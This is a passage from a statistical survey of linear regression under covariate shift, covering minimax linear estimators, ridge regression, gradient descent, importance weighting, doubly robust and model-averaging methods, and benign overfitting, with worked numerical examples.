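Call the largest value of $\sqrt{t_i}\,(1-c_i)$ the cutoff $\tau$. Each $c_i$ must then be at least $1-\tau/\sqrt{t_i}$, and there is no reason to make it larger, since that would add variance. Hence

$$c_i = \max\!\big(0,\ 1-\tau/\sqrt{t_i}\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives the equation for the cutoff, and with it the minimax linear risk:

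$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\sum_i\frac{1}{s_i}\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\sqrt{t_i}}{\tau}-1\Big) = r^2, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\sum_i \frac{t_i}{s_i}\,c_i .$$

Lei and colleagues write the cutoff as $\lambda$ because it acts as a ridge penalty. But ridge regression multiplies coefficient $i$ by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$, which depends on the source variance in that direction. The minimax factor depends on the target variance in that direction, and on the source variances only through the cutoff.

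With source variances of 1 and 1, target variances of 1 and 0.04, $\sigma^2/n_S = 0.5$ and $r=1$, the cutoff is $\tau = 1/3$, since $0.5\times(3-1) = 1$ and the second direction contributes nothing. The estimator multiplies the first coefficient by $2/3$ and sets the second to zero. Its worst-case risk is $0.5\times 2/3 = 0.333$, compared with $0.5\times 1.04 = 0.52$ for least squares. Ignoring the second coefficient adds at most 0.04 to the risk, which is less than the reduction from estimating the first one well.

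With 100 times as many samples, both factors are above 0.97 and the two risks are 0.00516 and 0.00520. Knowing $\Sigma_T$ now helps very little, consistent with the result for maximum likelihood.

In practice $r$ is unknown, so the cutoff becomes a tuning parameter. The target inputs are also only a sample, but replacing $\Sigma_T$ by its estimate inflates the risk by a factor of only about $1+O(\sqrt{d/n_U})$ when the inputs have light tails and $n_U$ is well above $d$. A sample matrix $\hat\Sigma_S$ will hardly ever share its eigenvectors exactly with $\Sigma_T$. The analyst then has to find $C$ numerically:

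$$\min_{C,\,q}\ \Big\{ r^2 q + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_TC\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}C^\top\big)\Big\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad (C-I)^\top\Sigma_T(C-I)\preceq qI .$$

This is a convex program, so standard software finds the global minimum in polynomial time. (For the case where the coefficients also change, Lei and colleagues use a similar program with two matrices.)

### How much a nonlinear estimator could gain

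If the matrices share eigenvectors, or if all target inputs lie along a single line, the worst-case risk of the linear estimator is at most 1.25 times that of the best estimator of any kind. In the example, no method can therefore have a worst-case risk below $0.333/1.25 \approx 0.267$.

This improves on an earlier lower bound by Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*. For one output and equal coefficients, their bound on the worst-case excess risk is

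$$\frac{0.006\,(d-1)\,\sigma^2}{R_S\,n_S + n_T},$$

provided that $d$ is at least 21. Here $R_S$ is the largest ratio of source variance to target variance in any direction. A single direction can therefore weaken the whole bound. With 21 features, no target labels and equal variances, the bound is $0.12\,\sigma^2/n_S$, against about $21\,\sigma^2/n_S$ for least squares. If the target variance in one direction falls to a hundredth, least squares improves slightly, to about $20\,\sigma^2/n_S$, but the bound falls to $0.0012\,\sigma^2/n_S$ and is almost 17,000 times too low. The bound from the minimax linear estimator adds up the ratios $t_i/s_i$ over all directions and doesn't have this problem.

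The earlier theorem is more general, though, because it also allows a coefficient gap. Suppose $\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta$ can be as large as $\Delta^2$. Without target labels, and for $\Delta$ large compared with the source sampling error, the bound is $\Delta^2/100$ however much source data there is. The argument from two targets with the same inputs gave the larger bound $\Delta^2$. With target labels and a large gap, the bound becomes $(d-1)\sigma^2/(256\,n_T)$, which no longer depends on $n_S$. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues ran simulations with 50 target samples, in which extra source samples kept lowering the error when the gap was small and stopped helping when it was large.

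When the eigenvectors differ, the factor of 1.25 has no proof. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, provide a guarantee for any pair of matrices. If $\beta$ has length at most 1, their lower bound for every estimator is

$$\max_{F}\ \operatorname{tr}\Big[\Sigma_T\Big(F^{-1}+\frac{n_S}{\sigma^2}\Sigma_S\Big)^{-1}\Big],$$

where $F$ ranges over positive semidefinite matrices with trace at most $1/\pi^2$. If $\beta$ were Gaussian with covariance $F$, the inverse in round brackets would be the uncertainty left after $n_S$ samples. The bound is thus the average risk under the hardest prior of limited size.

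They then prove that this maximum equals the minimum of a convex program very close to the one above, with $1/\pi^2$ in place of $r^2$. They compute their estimator by solving the same kind of program with larger constants. The estimator applies a linear transformation, which they call preconditioning, to the source estimate. Comparing the constants shows that its error is within a factor of ten of the best possible if the inputs are Gaussian, the noise variance is 1 and no source variance exceeds 1. If the noise variance is 0.1, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 62. The estimator uses the population matrix $\Sigma_S$ instead of the sample version, so random variation in the inputs adds error even when the outputs have no noise. Least squares would recover $\beta$ exactly in that case.

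In the two-input example, their lower bound is 0.084, about a third of the 0.267 that follows from the factor of 1.25. Their bound is therefore useful only where the sharper result doesn't apply.

### Why ridge regression is still best on average

Instead of the worst case, consider the average over a prior in which each coefficient is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$. With shared eigenvectors, the average excess risk in direction $i$ is

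$$t_i\Big[(1-c_i)^2\,v + c_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_S s_i}\Big].$$

The target variance multiplies the whole bracket, so it doesn't affect the best $c_i$, which is $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n_S v)$. This is ordinary ridge regression, fitted as if there were no shift. Lei and colleagues prove the same for matrices that don't share eigenvectors. On average, each direction contributes its own bias, so the best $c_i$ in one direction doesn't depend on the others. In the worst case it does, because only the largest bias counts while the variances add up.

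The averages below are for the same example and are taken over coefficient vectors of length 1 with random direction. For linear estimators, this gives the same result as a Gaussian prior with $v = 0.5$.

| Estimator | Worst-case risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Minimax linear | 0.333 | 0.298 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.52$ (best worst case) | 0.342 | 0.286 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ (best average) | 0.380 | 0.260 |

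Ridge regression with a suitable penalty is nearly as good as the minimax estimator in the worst case here, and better on average. The gap in worst-case risk can be much larger with many features. Lei and colleagues construct a case with equal source variances in which about $d^{1/4}$ target directions have variance 1 and the rest, which together account for most of the target variance, have variance $1/\sqrt d$. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients equally, while the minimax estimator drops those in the low-variance directions and keeps most of those in the high-variance ones. For any penalty, the worst-case risk of ridge regression is then at least $d^{1/4}/2$ times that of the minimax estimator, which is a factor of 5 with 10,000 features but only about 1.3 with 50.

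The simulations used 2,000 source samples, 50 features, noise variance 1 and 2,000 unlabelled target samples, with results averaged over 40 runs. The $i$-th target variance was proportional to $1/i$, and the source variances fell at varying speeds. The proposed estimator had a lower error than both ridge regression on the source and a variant that shrinks according to the target variances. Its advantage was greater when the source and target variances differed more and when the signal was stronger. Rotating the eigenvectors made little difference.

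These results are surprising because the simulated coefficient vectors also pointed in random directions. The paper's theorem implies that no fixed linear estimator can beat ridge regression with the right penalty on average in that setting. The minimax estimator's advantage probably comes from the tuning, for which every method could use 200 labelled target samples, or from the particular coefficient vectors drawn. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that the minimax estimator is better for typical coefficients.

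### Replacing target data with source data in gradient descent

Many linear models are too large to fit by solving the least squares equations, so analysts train them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts with all coefficients at zero and goes through the samples one at a time. After each sample, it subtracts $(x^\top b-y)\,x$ times a small step size from the current coefficients $b$. The step size shrinks during training. SGD learns quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and after a limited number of samples the coefficients in the other directions are still near zero. This has a similar effect to ridge shrinkage.

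Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, ask how many source samples can replace $n_T$ target samples. Let the two matrices share eigenvectors, and let $R$ be the largest ratio $t_i/s_i$ among the directions that SGD would learn from the target samples. Training on source data alone then matches training on target data, up to a constant that depends on the ratio of signal to noise, if

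$$\frac{n_S}{\log n_S} \ \ge\ \frac{4R}{\alpha D}\Big(\frac{n_T}{\log n_T}\Big)^2 .$$

$D$ is the effective number of directions that SGD learns from the target, and $\alpha$ describes the tails of the inputs and equals 3 for Gaussian ones. If the source varies enough in the target's main directions, on the order of $n_T^2$ source samples are therefore sufficient, though not always necessary. With a fixed number of features and a large sample, the bound for source-only training reduces to the familiar $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})/n_S$, up to constants and a logarithm. The required source sample then grows only about in proportion to $n_T$, as it does for least squares. The $n_T^2$ requirement is larger because it covers any number of features, even infinitely many.

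If some labelled target data are available, the analyst can train on the source and then continue training on the target (fine-tuning). This relaxes the condition. The source no longer has to cover the directions in which the target varies most, because a few target samples are enough to learn those. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the target varies strongly in the first input and weakly in about $2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ others. The source varies almost only in the second input, and only the first two coefficients are nonzero.

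| Training data | Samples for an excess risk of $\epsilon$ | With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and all constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | at least $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Source only | at least $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Source, then target | $\epsilon^{-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$ source and $\epsilon^{-1}\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ target | $1.4\times10^{7}$ source and $1.9\times10^{8}$ target |

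Source data alone give very little information about the first coefficient, and estimates from target data alone are noisy in all the weak directions. Using both avoids most of each problem, but it reduces the number of target samples needed only at high accuracy. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the same constants, the combined method would need about 2,100 target samples, more than the 1,000 needed with target data alone.

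Their simulations used 200 features and reversed the order of the $k$ largest source variances, so that the source varied least where the target varied most. Each model trained on 5,000 source samples before fine-tuning. In the target's strongest direction, the source variance was 1/25 of the target variance for $k = 5$, 1/100 for $k = 10$ and 1/400 for $k = 20$. For $k = 5$, training on source data alone worked as well as training on target data. For $k = 10$, it did clearly worse, but a little fine-tuning removed the difference. For $k = 20$, the source data hardly helped, since fine-tuning needed almost as many target samples as training from scratch.

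### When gradient descent is optimal

Liu and colleagues compare SGD with their lower bound. SGD behaves roughly like a preconditioner that multiplies the coefficients in the strongest source directions by 1 and the rest by 0. It does this without being given either matrix, so it is optimal only if the target doesn't depend too much on the directions it leaves out.

They assume that the source variances fall like $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, and that the target matrix is at most a constant times $\Sigma_S^{1+p}$. The exponent $p$ describes the shift. It is zero if the importance weights are bounded, positive if the target concentrates on the source's strong directions, and negative if the target can vary relatively more in the weak ones. When $\beta$ has length at most 1, the worst-case risk of SGD falls like $n_S^{-(1+p)a/(a+1)}$ for $-1<p<1/a$, and like $1/n_S$ for larger $p$. Up to logarithms,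 no method has a better rate over the same class of targets. For $a = 2$:

| Shift exponent $p$ | Rate | Increase in samples needed to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | $n_S^{-1}$ | 2 times |
| 0 | $n_S^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 times |
| −1/2 | $n_S^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |

Rates slower than $1/n_S$ are consistent with the results for least squares, because they apply when the sample is still too small to make estimating every coefficient worthwhile. SGD learns about $n_S^{1/(a+1)}$ directions, so with 50 features and $a=2$ it needs on the order of $50^3 = 125{,}000$ samples to learn them all. With fewer samples, leaving out the weak directions reduces the risk. For example, with 1,000 samples, unit noise variance and no shift, the minimax linear estimator has a worst-case risk of about 0.009, compared with 0.05 for least squares.

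Plain SGD is no longer optimal if the coefficients in the weak directions can be much larger. Liu and colleagues assume $\sum_i s_i^{1-q}\beta_i^2 \le 1$, where $q=1$ gives the ordinary limit on length and smaller values allow larger coefficients in weak directions. They prove that plain SGD is optimal up to logarithms when $a=2$ and $q\ge 1/2$. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, lets the method learn more directions from the same data and extends the range to $q>1/6$.

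The target risk can also stay flat while the source risk falls. Suppose $a=2$ and the target varies equally in the ten strongest source directions, with a variance of 0.01 in each and less in the others. The worst-case risk stays near 0.01 until SGD has learned the tenth direction, which takes about 1,000 samples, and then falls like $n_S^{-2/3}$. Liu and colleagues compare this to the sudden improvement of large language models on some tasks as their training data grow. In the linear model the risk falls more gradually, since going from 1,000 to 8,000 samples divides it by only four.

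## Reweighting the source data

When a linear model is misspecified, the coefficients that best fit the source can be wrong for the target even if $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both populations. Importance weighting corrects this by giving more weight to source cases whose inputs are more common in the target than in the source. It needs no target labels, but it can make the estimate much noisier.

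### Recovering the best target line

Let $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ be the importance weight. For any coefficient vector $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)(y-x^\top b)^2\big] = \int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-x^\top b)^2\mid x\big]\,dx = \mathbb{E}_T\big[(y-x^\top b)^2\big].$$

The last step requires that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both populations and that the source has some density wherever the target does. The weighted source losses then have the target error as their mean. Minimizing their sum gives weighted least squares,

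$$\hat\beta_w = (X_S^\top W X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top W y_S,$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. As the source sample grows, $\hat\beta_w$ approaches $\beta_T$, the best target line, even if the true relation is curved.

In the earlier example with $y=x^2$, the two populations had no inputs in common, so weights could not help. Suppose instead that the source inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$ and the target inputs on $[1,2]$. The weight is 2 above $x=1$ and 0 below, so weighting drops the lower half of the source. The unweighted line is $2x-2/3$, with a squared error of 0.089 on the target. The weighted line is $3x-13/6$, with an error of 0.0056.

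If the output also has noise, dropping half the data increases the variance. For large samples, the variance term on the target is about $4\sigma^2/n_S$ with weights and $2\sigma^2/n_S$ without. Weighting removes a squared bias of $1/12$, so it lowers the target error only when $n_S$ is above about $24\sigma^2$, or 96 samples for a noise variance of 4.

Weighting does nothing about true model shift. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the expected outputs in the two populations. Weighted least squares approaches the best line for a population with the target's inputs and the source's relation, which differs from $\beta_T$ by

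$$\Sigma_T^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[x\,(f_S(x)-f_T(x))\big].$$

If both relations are exactly linear, the whole gap $\delta$ comes from a change in the relation. Otherwise, part of $\delta$ also comes from fitting a line to a curve over different inputs, and weighting removes only that part. This is consistent with the Boston hospitals, where reweighting the patients barely changed the scores.

### What large weights cost

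For large samples, Lei and colleagues show that $\hat\beta_w$ is approximately normal around $\beta_T$ with covariance $M/n_S$, where

$$M = \Sigma_T^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[w(x)\,(a_T(x)^2+\sigma^2)\,xx^\top\big]\,\Sigma_T^{-1}$$

and $a_T(x)$ is the error of the best target line at $x$. The expected excess target risk is then about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T M)/n_S$. The weight appears inside the average, so the risk is high if the target often has inputs that are rare in the source.

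A simpler measure of the precision lost by reweighting is the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, which equals the average weight over the target. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that this quantity controls how accurately weighted source losses estimate target error. As a rule of thumb, $n_S$ weighted source cases give about as precise an estimate as $n_S/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ target cases.

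Take 20 independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in the source and 1.5 in the target. The weight is

$$w(x) = 1.5^{-10}\,e^{\|x\|^2/6}.$$

A source case with the average squared length of 20 has a weight of 0.49. About one case in 200 has a squared length above 40, and its weight is more than 13.6. For a target variance $t$ between 0 and 2, the second moment of the weights is $(t(2-t))^{-1/2}$ per input, which is 1.155 at $t = 1.5$. Over 20 inputs the product is 17.8, so 10,000 weighted source cases are equivalent to about 560 target cases.

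The loss from weighting is even greater when estimating the coefficients, because the cases with large weights also have long input vectors. If the linear model is correct, the formula for $M$ gives weighted least squares an excess risk 35.5 times that of least squares on $n_S$ target samples. Unweighted least squares on the source data is then unbiased, and its excess risk is only 1.5 times that of the same target-sample fit.

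The second moment becomes infinite at a target variance of 2, even with a single input. The formula for $M$ then gives an infinite variance, although the variance of unweighted least squares only doubles. In the running example, where the second input has ten times as much variance in the target, weighting Gaussian inputs leaves the gap term at 0.09 and makes the variance from the formula infinite.

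The sample may not reveal the problem. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives which moments of the importance weights between two Gaussians are finite. When the target variance is 1.5, only moments below the third are. An estimate of the second moment from the observed weights therefore has infinite variance, and it will usually be too low because the sample misses the rare, very large weights.

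Cortes and colleagues also give finite-sample bounds for losses between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds $B$, then for a fixed predictor, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\text{target error} \le \text{weighted source error} + \frac{2B\log(1/\epsilon)}{3n_S} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\log(1/\epsilon)}{n_S}} .$$

If the target variance in the Gaussian example is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the second moment is again 17.8, but no weight exceeds 1,024. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the two added terms total 0.31, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. For unbounded weights with a finite second moment, the added error in the paper's simplest bound shrinks like $n_S^{-3/8}$, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of $n_S^{-1/2}$.

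Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier with exact importance weights. It learned quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, which is just large enough for the weights to have a finite second moment. When the ratio was 0.3, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. When the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's, the largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so a few extreme points dominate however much data there is.

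An analyst can also cap the weights. In the same experiment with the ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it increased the error. Replacing each weight with the average within its quantile worked better. Dividing all the weights by their sum, another common adjustment, does not change the least-squares minimizer.

Limiting large weights has more theoretical support in kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite number of features. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that if the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, the bound for unweighted fitting still goes to zero but is no longer optimal. Limiting the large weights gives the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. If the weights are bounded and the model is correct, unweighted fitting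 has the same rate as weighted fitting. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) finds the same for a faster approximate method. The case against weighting a correct model is therefore strongest when there are few features or the weights are bounded.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

The weights are usually unknown. Lei and colleagues estimate them much as the Boston researchers did, with a regression that predicts whether an input came from the source (labelled 0) or the target (labelled 1). With equal numbers of each, the best possible prediction is

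$$\alpha(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{\alpha(x)}{1-\alpha(x)} .$$

If $n_S$ and $n_U$ differ, the analyst also multiplies by $n_S/n_U$. Kernel mean matching, an older method, finds weights only for the training points, but the fitted function also applies to new inputs, so cross-validation is possible.

The classifier has to be flexible enough to detect the shift. In the Gaussian example, the log of the weight is a constant plus $\|x\|^2/6$. A logistic regression on the 20 inputs alone would give every case a weight close to 1, because both populations have mean zero. Adding the squares of the inputs solves this. The weight is also sensitive to small changes in $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is near 1, since a prediction of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and one of 0.98 gives a weight of 49.

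Estimating the weights adds error. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) derives two extra contributions to the variance of the coefficients, one from the source inputs and one from the target inputs. A standard error that treats the weights as known omits both. Theory for estimated weights also often assumes that the true weights are bounded, but in the Gaussian example they are unbounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops an estimator for this case.

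Computing the weights from fewer inputs makes them less variable. If the output depends on only two of the 20 inputs and the model uses only those two, weights computed from them have a second moment of 1.33, compared with 17.8 for weights computed from all 20. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a general version for a summary of the inputs that keeps everything relevant to the output. Weights computed from the summary never give a higher leading term in the target risk than weights computed from all the inputs, and usually give a lower one, even if the model is misspecified. Finding such a summary is difficult because leaving out a variable that affects the output can turn covariate shift into model shift.

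### Protecting against errors in the weights

Doubly robust methods combine the estimated weights $\hat w$ with a first guess at the regression function, called a pilot. The pilot $g$ can be any flexible model fitted to the source. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) introduced this approach for covariate shift. It splits the data in two, and fits the weights and the pilot on one half for use on the other. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, minimize

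$$\frac1{n_S}\sum_{i}\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-x_i^\top b)^2-(g(x_i)-x_i^\top b)^2\Big] + \frac1{n_U}\sum_{j}\big(g(x_j')-x_j'^\top b\big)^2,$$

where the $x_j'$ are the unlabelled target inputs. The last sum treats the pilot's predictions as if they were target labels, and the first corrects for the pilot's errors on the source.

For a linear model, setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form, with $\hat\Sigma_U$ the second-moment matrix of the target sample:

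$$\hat b = \hat\Sigma_U^{-1}\Big[\frac1{n_U}\sum_j x_j'\,g(x_j') + \frac1{n_S}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,x_i\,\big(y_i-g(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

With unlimited data and with $\hat w$ and $g$ held fixed, the error of $\hat b$ relative to $\beta_T$ is

$$\Sigma_T^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,x\,(f(x)-g(x))\big].$$

This is zero if either the weights or the pilot is exactly right. If both are slightly wrong, the two errors multiply. The derivation allows $f$ to be nonlinear but assumes it is the same in both populations, so the method does not protect against model shift.

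Lee and Ma prove a finite-sample version for bounded outputs. The excess target risk is at most four times the product of the root mean squared errors of the weights and the pilot, plus sampling error terms that depend on the class of predictors and shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ in their neural network example. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The corresponding bound for plain weighting contains the error in the weights instead of the product, so it shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$.

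They also state a faster rate of $1/n$ for correct models with a fixed number of parameters, however inaccurate the weights and the pilot are. This cannot be true in general. Suppose that the target inputs have 1.5 times the source variance in every direction, every estimated weight is 1 and the pilot always predicts 0. Then $\hat b$ converges to $\Sigma_T^{-1}\Sigma_S\beta$, which is two thirds of the true coefficient vector. A rate of $1/n$ requires the product of the errors in the weights and the pilot to shrink at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$.

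Both theorems of Lee and Ma assume a correct model. If that model is linear and of moderate size, unweighted least squares is enough. The method is more useful when the final model is a straight line but the pilot model can fit a curve. The error formula covers this case, but their theorems don't. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out that doubly robust methods typically need modelling assumptions about the weights or the regression function, and can be slow to compute.

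### Averaging over the strength of the correction

An analyst can also weight the source data by $w(x)^\nu$, with $\nu$ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the Gaussian example, the weighted source inputs behave like inputs with a variance between 1 and 1.5. The values below are the excess risk of a correct linear model relative to least squares on $n_S$ target samples, calculated with the large-sample formula in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*.

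| Exponent $\nu$ | Apparent input variance | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 5.5 |
| 1 (full weights) | 1.50 | 35.5 |

Most of the added variance comes from the last part of the correction, as the exponent on the weights approaches 1. The best exponent depends on the sample size, the noise and how wrong the linear model is, and the analyst doesn't fully know the last two.

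*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* therefore fits the model for a range of exponents, such as 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and averages the coefficient vectors. The fully weighted fit has little bias in large samples, so the method measures an average's bias by how far its predictions on the target inputs are from that fit's. It adds a penalty for variance and chooses the proportions that minimize the total. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

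The paper proves two guarantees under bounded weights and some conditions on the estimation error. If the model is misspecified, the ratio of the chosen average's error to that of the best possible average approaches 1. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample size, for example like $\log n$, the chosen proportions concentrate on exponents near 0.

The first guarantee is weaker than it sounds because its error includes the squared difference between the true curve and the best target line, which no amount of data removes. Full weighting also converges to the best target line, so its ratio approaches 1 under the same assumptions. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer averaging over full weighting, and evidence for averaging has to come from finite samples.

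The simulations used six inputs, a linear model that left out cubic and interaction terms, and 50 to 200 source samples. Unweighted least squares did well when the sample was small and the output noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. The average with the $\log n$ penalty was competitive throughout. When the linear model was correct, the share of the average given to the unweighted fit rose towards 1 as the source sample grew to 1,600.

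The real data came from US birth certificates. The task was to predict birth weight in kilograms from the mother's characteristics and details of the pregnancy, with births in 2016 as the source and births in 2024 as the target. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best of the ten methods in the same repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

| Source samples | Averaging, $\log n$ penalty | Unweighted | Full weights |
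|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

Averaging was best at every sample size, but the differences were small. With 200 samples, using unweighted least squares instead raised the error by about as much as a constant error of 19 grams would. Full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size, and capping the weights at their 90th percentile hardly helped.

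### Why weights have no effect on an interpolator

Weights matter only if the model has to compromise between training points. With at least as many features as samples, and linearly independent input vectors, some coefficient vector fits every point exactly. Weighting case $i$ by $w_i$ multiplies its equation by $\sqrt{w_i}$:

$$\sqrt{w_i}\;x_i^\top b = \sqrt{w_i}\;y_i .$$

Multiplying the equation $x_i^\top b = y_i$ by a positive weight does not change its solutions. The same vectors therefore fit all the points, and the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator, stays the same. Only a weight of zero can change the interpolator, because it removes the equation.

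Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, point this out for an analyst who pools source and target data and gives each dataset its own weight. They also show that, as the penalty goes to zero, weighted ridge regression approaches the same interpolator whatever the two weights are.

With a positive penalty, the weights affect the fitted coefficients. If two training points have inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, outputs of 1, and weights of 1 and 9, minimizing the sum of weighted squared errors plus $\|b\|^2$ gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9. If both weights are 1, both coefficients are 0.5. As the penalty shrinks to zero, both coefficients approach 1 in either case.

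Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. In the same example, gradient descent starting from zero with a step size of 0.05 gives coefficients of 0.40 and 0.997 after 10 steps, and both are within 0.0001 of 1 after 200 steps. The weights change how fast the model fits each point but not the coefficients it converges to. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this early effect for overparameterized networks.

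The argument also applies to some neural networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that a linearized network (one that is linear in its parameters) reaches the same interpolator with or without reweighting if it is trained without regularization until its training error reaches zero. For classifiers, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reviews experiments in which weights had no lasting effect under common losses unless regularization was added. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), earlier work on deep networks also found that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

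## Covariate shift with more features than samples

With more features than samples, the minimum-norm interpolator fits the noise in the source outputs along with the signal. For some input distributions, its excess risk on the source still goes to zero as the sample grows, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Under covariate shift, whether the excess risk on the target also goes to zero depends on the directions in which the target inputs vary. The results below assume that the source and target populations have the same coefficients $\beta$, unless stated otherwise.

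### Major and minor directions

The first $k$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma_S$, ordered by their source variances $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d$, are the major directions, and the rest are the minor directions. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), overfitting can be benign when the major directions are few and contain most of the signal, and the minor directions are many and have similar variances.

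For example, suppose there are 100 samples, 10 major directions with variance 1, and 10,000 minor directions with variance 0.001. The minor part of each input vector has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two different samples' minor parts is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. The minor parts are therefore nearly perpendicular.

Suppose that the coefficients $b$ on the major directions leave a vector of residuals. The shortest minor coefficient vector that fits these residuals exactly has a squared length of about a tenth of theirs. The interpolator therefore approximately minimizes

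$$\|b\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\|y_S - X_{\text{major}}\,b\|^2 ,$$

which is ridge regression on the 10 major directions with a penalty of $10/100 = 0.1$. On a new source case, each training residual changes the prediction by only about 1% of its size (an inner product of 0.1 divided by 10). The noise in 100 training outputs then adds about $100\times 0.01^2\sigma^2 = 0.01\sigma^2$ to the error through the minor directions, even though the model fits all of it.

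In general, the minor directions add to any explicit ridge penalty $\lambda$. Two effective ranks describe how well this works:

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda + \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{j>k}s_j, \qquad r_k = \frac{n_S\tilde\lambda}{s_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(n_S\tilde\lambda)^2}{\sum_{j>k}s_j^2}.$$

The minor directions act like a ridge penalty only if the rank $r_k$ is well above $n_S$. Noise fitted along these directions adds about $\sigma^2 n_S/R_k$ to the error on new predictions, so a larger rank $R_k$ reduces this error. In the example, both ranks are 10,000. Adding one minor direction with a variance of 0.1 would cut $r_k$ to 101 but $R_k$ only to 5,100. The ridge approximation would then be poor unless we counted that direction as major.

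These conditions are hard to verify from an estimated matrix. Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, construct a change in the second-moment matrix that is negligible relative to the matrix's overall size but raises the variance from almost zero to about $0.17\sigma^2$. The training and test inputs change together in their analysis, so this is not covariate shift. Still, it shows that an estimate of $\Sigma_S$ can be accurate in its large eigenvalues and lead to the wrong conclusion about whether overfitting is benign.

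### A bound under covariate shift

Tang and colleagues bound the target risk of ridge regression, including the interpolator at $\lambda=0$, for any target matrix. Let $t_j$ be the average squared target input along source direction $j$, and $t_{\max}$ the largest target variance in any minor direction. Let $\rho_{\max}$ be the largest ratio of target to source variance among the major directions and their combinations. If the source inputs have light tails, $r_k > n_S$ and the sample is large enough, then with high probability and up to constants,

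$$\text{variance} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\Big[\sum_{j\le k}\frac{t_j}{s_j} + \sum_{j>k}\frac{s_jt_j}{\tilde\lambda^2}\Big],$$

$$\text{bias} \lesssim \Big[\tilde\lambda^2\sum_{j\le k}\frac{\beta_j^2}{s_j} + \sum_{j>k}s_j\beta_j^2\Big]\Big(\rho_{\max} + \frac{t_{\max}}{\tilde\lambda}\Big).$$

The sum over major directions in the variance is the familiar $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})$, restricted to those $k$ directions. A shift in these directions has the same effect as in a small regression with $k$ features. It also affects the sample size the theorem requires, which can grow as slowly as $k$ or as fast as $k^3$.

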